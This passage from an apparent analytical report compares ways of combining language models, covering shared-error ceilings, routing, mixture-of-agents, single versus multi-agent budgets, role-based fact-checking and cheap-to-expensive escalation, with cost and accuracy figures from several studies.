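If each review costs $2, catching an error by reviewing split votes costs about $5 in Kohli's panel and $560 in the trap panel. In the trap panel, reviewing randomly chosen answers would be far cheaper. Even in Kohli's panel, reviewing split votes takes only about a quarter fewer reviews per error than reviewing at random, so the other eight agents are worth running only if they cost less than the review time they save.

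### Questions that every model misses

The trap panel's limit of 20% is invented, but real pools of models have such limits too. In June 2026, Chen measured the all-wrong rate β on a collection of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tests used only part of the collection, and the last column gives the ceiling, 1 − β:

| Questions | Models | Every model wrong | β (95% interval) | Best single model | Best possible choice |
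|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 0.052 (0.030–0.081) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 0.079 (0.026–0.176) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0 (at most 0.03) | 84.6% | 100% |

On programming, β was about 3.1 times what the models' pairwise correlations predict, compared with about 2.5 times on mathematics. Both figures rest on very few questions. The mathematics grader was a program that matched final answers, so it could mark every model wrong if the answer key had an error or the right answer came in an unexpected form. The best model scored 83.6% on this benchmark, MATH-500, which is lower than leading models usually score and suggests that the grader did reject some right answers.

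Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions. Without the options, every model got the same 10 questions wrong, which gives a β of 0.127 (0.062–0.220). With them, at least one model had answered each question correctly. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Since the questions were the same, the format must explain the change.

Lucky guesses probably explain part of the perfect ceiling on multiple-choice science. If twenty models guess at random among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 99.7%, and no rule could reliably tell a lucky guess from knowledge. The free-response figure is a better indication of what the models knew, although the five language models that graded those answers may have shared errors of their own.

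A ceiling well above the best single model is useful only if some rule can find the right answers. Chen tested four routers that chose among 15 of the models on an easier mix of questions. The best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and perfect routing would have added 4.4 percentage points. One router achieved 9% of that gain, but the margin of error included zero. Another did slightly worse than always using the best model, and a third lost more accuracy than perfect routing would have gained. The last router was a language model, and it sent every question to the same model. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right. Chen didn't train a router on the full collection, or on harder questions with more room for improvement.

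### More samples of one model or several different models

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made an influential case for mixing models. In its method, several models answer a question and another model uses their answers to write a new one. Using more models, and more varied ones, improved the results.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same six models, then replaced their six answers with six samples from the best model, WizardLM. The score is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred an answer to GPT-4's own, corrected for length. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, and the other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9%. The answers combined from all six models scored 59.1%, and those combined from six WizardLM samples scored 65.7%. Most of the other models were much weaker, so the mixture gave the final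 writer worse answers to work from.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. Sampling the best model for each test beat all 13 mixtures on all three tests, but to choose that model, a developer must know in advance what kind of question is coming. When they combined the three kinds of question into one test, two mixtures beat sampling one model, by only 0.17 and 0.35 points.

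Chen's results suggest that the problem is unequal quality. Across all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. Chen then took six models with similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%) and compared three votes from different models with three samples from the best of them. The different models were 2.7 points more accurate on average, and they did better in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models, compared with 0.80 between samples of one model. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Mixing models of similar ability seems to improve accuracy a little, while adding a clearly weaker model to a simple vote usually lowers it.

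### How many models, and which ones

Chen also derives a rule for how many models to buy. By the formula for the variance of an average, adding one model to a panel of k reduces the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/(k(k + 1)). If each unit of variance removed is worth v and another model costs c, the addition pays as long as

k(k + 1) ≤ vσ²(1 − ρ)/c

If vσ²/c is 20, the rule gives five models when errors are independent, four at a correlation of 0.4, three at 0.7, and two at 0.9. The rule is approximate because it treats v as constant, although each further reduction in variance may be worth more or less than the last. It also uses only ρ to describe how errors are related, so it gives the same number for the trap panel as for a panel with smooth difficulty and the same ρ.

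Choosing the most accurate models isn't always best. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that this choice is best if the models' errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a second strong model may repeat the first one's answers. On one medical true-or-false question in the paper, a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% voted for the wrong answer, while four models from different developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, voted three to one for the right answer.

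Their method adds models one at a time, each time picking the one whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about the right answer, given the answers of the models already in the group. Estimating that reduction requires questions with known answers. On two question-answering datasets and one set of film reviews, the method did better than choosing the most accurate models, for the same number of calls.

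Turkmen and colleagues also use a Gaussian copula to calculate the lowest error rate a panel can reach if all pairs of models have the same correlation. For models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with a tetrachoric correlation of 0.5, even an infinite panel is wrong 22.9% of the time. The limit may be higher for real pools, since the copula underestimates shared failures.

### Giving one agent the whole budget

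Comparing one agent with a team can be misleading if the team uses more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same number of tokens for reasoning. They tested five kinds of team, including debate and a group of independent agents with a judge, on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for debate, the best team. The single agent matched or beat the teams at larger budgets. The teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

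Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If agents pass one another summaries of what a single agent could read in full, the summaries can't contain more information about the answer than the full text. The argument assumes that the single agent makes good use of everything it reads, which can fail when the text is long or cluttered. It also doesn't apply when a second agent knows something the first doesn't, which is the main reason to use a different model as a checker.

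Dividing up the work can still help. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a team whose agents didn't communicate lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

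The financial task suited a team because separate agents could study news, company filings and operations, whereas each step in Minecraft depends on the one before. The gain in finance is therefore evidence for dividing work, but it provides little evidence about having several agents check the same answer. The same is true of the gain from Anthropic's research system, in which a team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test. Much of that gain may also come from using more tokens. On a separate test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

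Coordinating a team takes many more turns as the team grows. A single agent in the study by Kim and colleagues took 7.2 turns on average, while the most heavily coordinated kind of team took 44.3. Doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns, according to their fitted curve. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per token as a team with a coordinator, and five times as many as the most heavily coordinated team.

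Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because it comes from six benchmarks and the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

### Size, repetition and roles in fact-checking

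*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to use more compute on the same task. Models read identical evidence for 300 claims and classified each claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or impossible to judge from the evidence. The baseline was a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The alternatives were a Qwen model three times as large, a vote among five judgments by the small model, and a "Tribunal" of several roles.

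In the Tribunal, two agents quote evidence for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without seeing what the first two agents said it showed. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains. In the table, a "wrong decision" is any wrong verdict other than "not enough information":

| Procedure | Right verdicts | Wrong decisions | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
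|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 186 | 50 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Larger judge | 156 | 28 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Vote of five, small model | 196 | 49 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal, small model | 164 | 36 | 17,244 | 111 |

The vote gave ten more correct verdicts than the small judge but used five times as many tokens, or about 450,000 extra tokens per additional correct verdict. Keeping the small judge's verdict unless the Tribunal reached one of its own gave 195 correct verdicts with similar token use, so neither repetition (the vote) nor roles (the Tribunal) had a clear advantage.

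The larger judge did worse because it more often returned a verdict of insufficient evidence, which was correct for only 45 of the claims. It made 22 fewer wrong decisions than the small judge, but failed to decide 52 more claims that it should have decided. The larger judge is the better choice if a wrong decision is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless verdict of insufficient evidence.

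The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims. If a person had to handle each one, their time could easily cost more than the tokens. Changing the auditor didn't help. Between 77% and 81% of the Tribunal's decisions were right whether the auditor was the small Qwen model, the larger one or a Gemma model from Google. Pavlíček and colleagues used only fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so a leading model might give a different result.

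### Cheaper checks

A second agent can sometimes read existing answers instead of answering the question again. When Yang and colleagues had a judge read only the points where several agents' reasoning diverged, it used 973 tokens per question. A judge that read the agents' full solutions used 1,762, and a model that read them and then solved the problem again used 2,046. These counts exclude the tokens used to produce the original answers. Measuring how unlikely an answer is according to a second model also requires that model only to read the answer, though comparing two full answers predicted errors better.

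Another way to save money is to call an expensive model only when a cheap one seems unsure. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if disagreement among the answers exceeded a threshold. GPT-5-nano was right 74.8% of the time and Opus 92.1%. On questions that Chen had not used to set the threshold, this method was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than passing the same number of questions to Opus at random. When Chen added noise to the measure of disagreement until it was almost useless, the advantage fell to about one point.

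A perfect warning of GPT-5-nano's mistakes would let the system match the accuracy of random selection with only 19% as many calls to Opus. But a real warning misses any mistake that GPT-5-nano repeats in all five answers. Escalating to Opus made sense only if the user needed more accuracy than GPT-5-nano could provide, because using GPT-5-nano for everything had the lowest cost per correct answer.

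An outside source can correct a mistake that all the agents share, and consulting it can take few tokens. *Peerify* (2026) tested models on checking claims made in peer reviews. Giving the model only the relevant passages took about 2,200 tokens per claim, compared with 21,000 for the full text. On one of the six benchmarks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.904 with the passages and 0.866 with the full text.

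Suppose a search corrects half of the errors that one agent in the trap panel makes, including half of those on traps, and adds no new ones. The agent's error rate falls from 30% to 15%, which is lower than a panel of any size could reach. If an error costs $1, the search is worth up to 15 cents per question, the price of fifteen more answers. But if the search returns the same copied web pages that the agents learned from, it will correct very few of the errors on traps.
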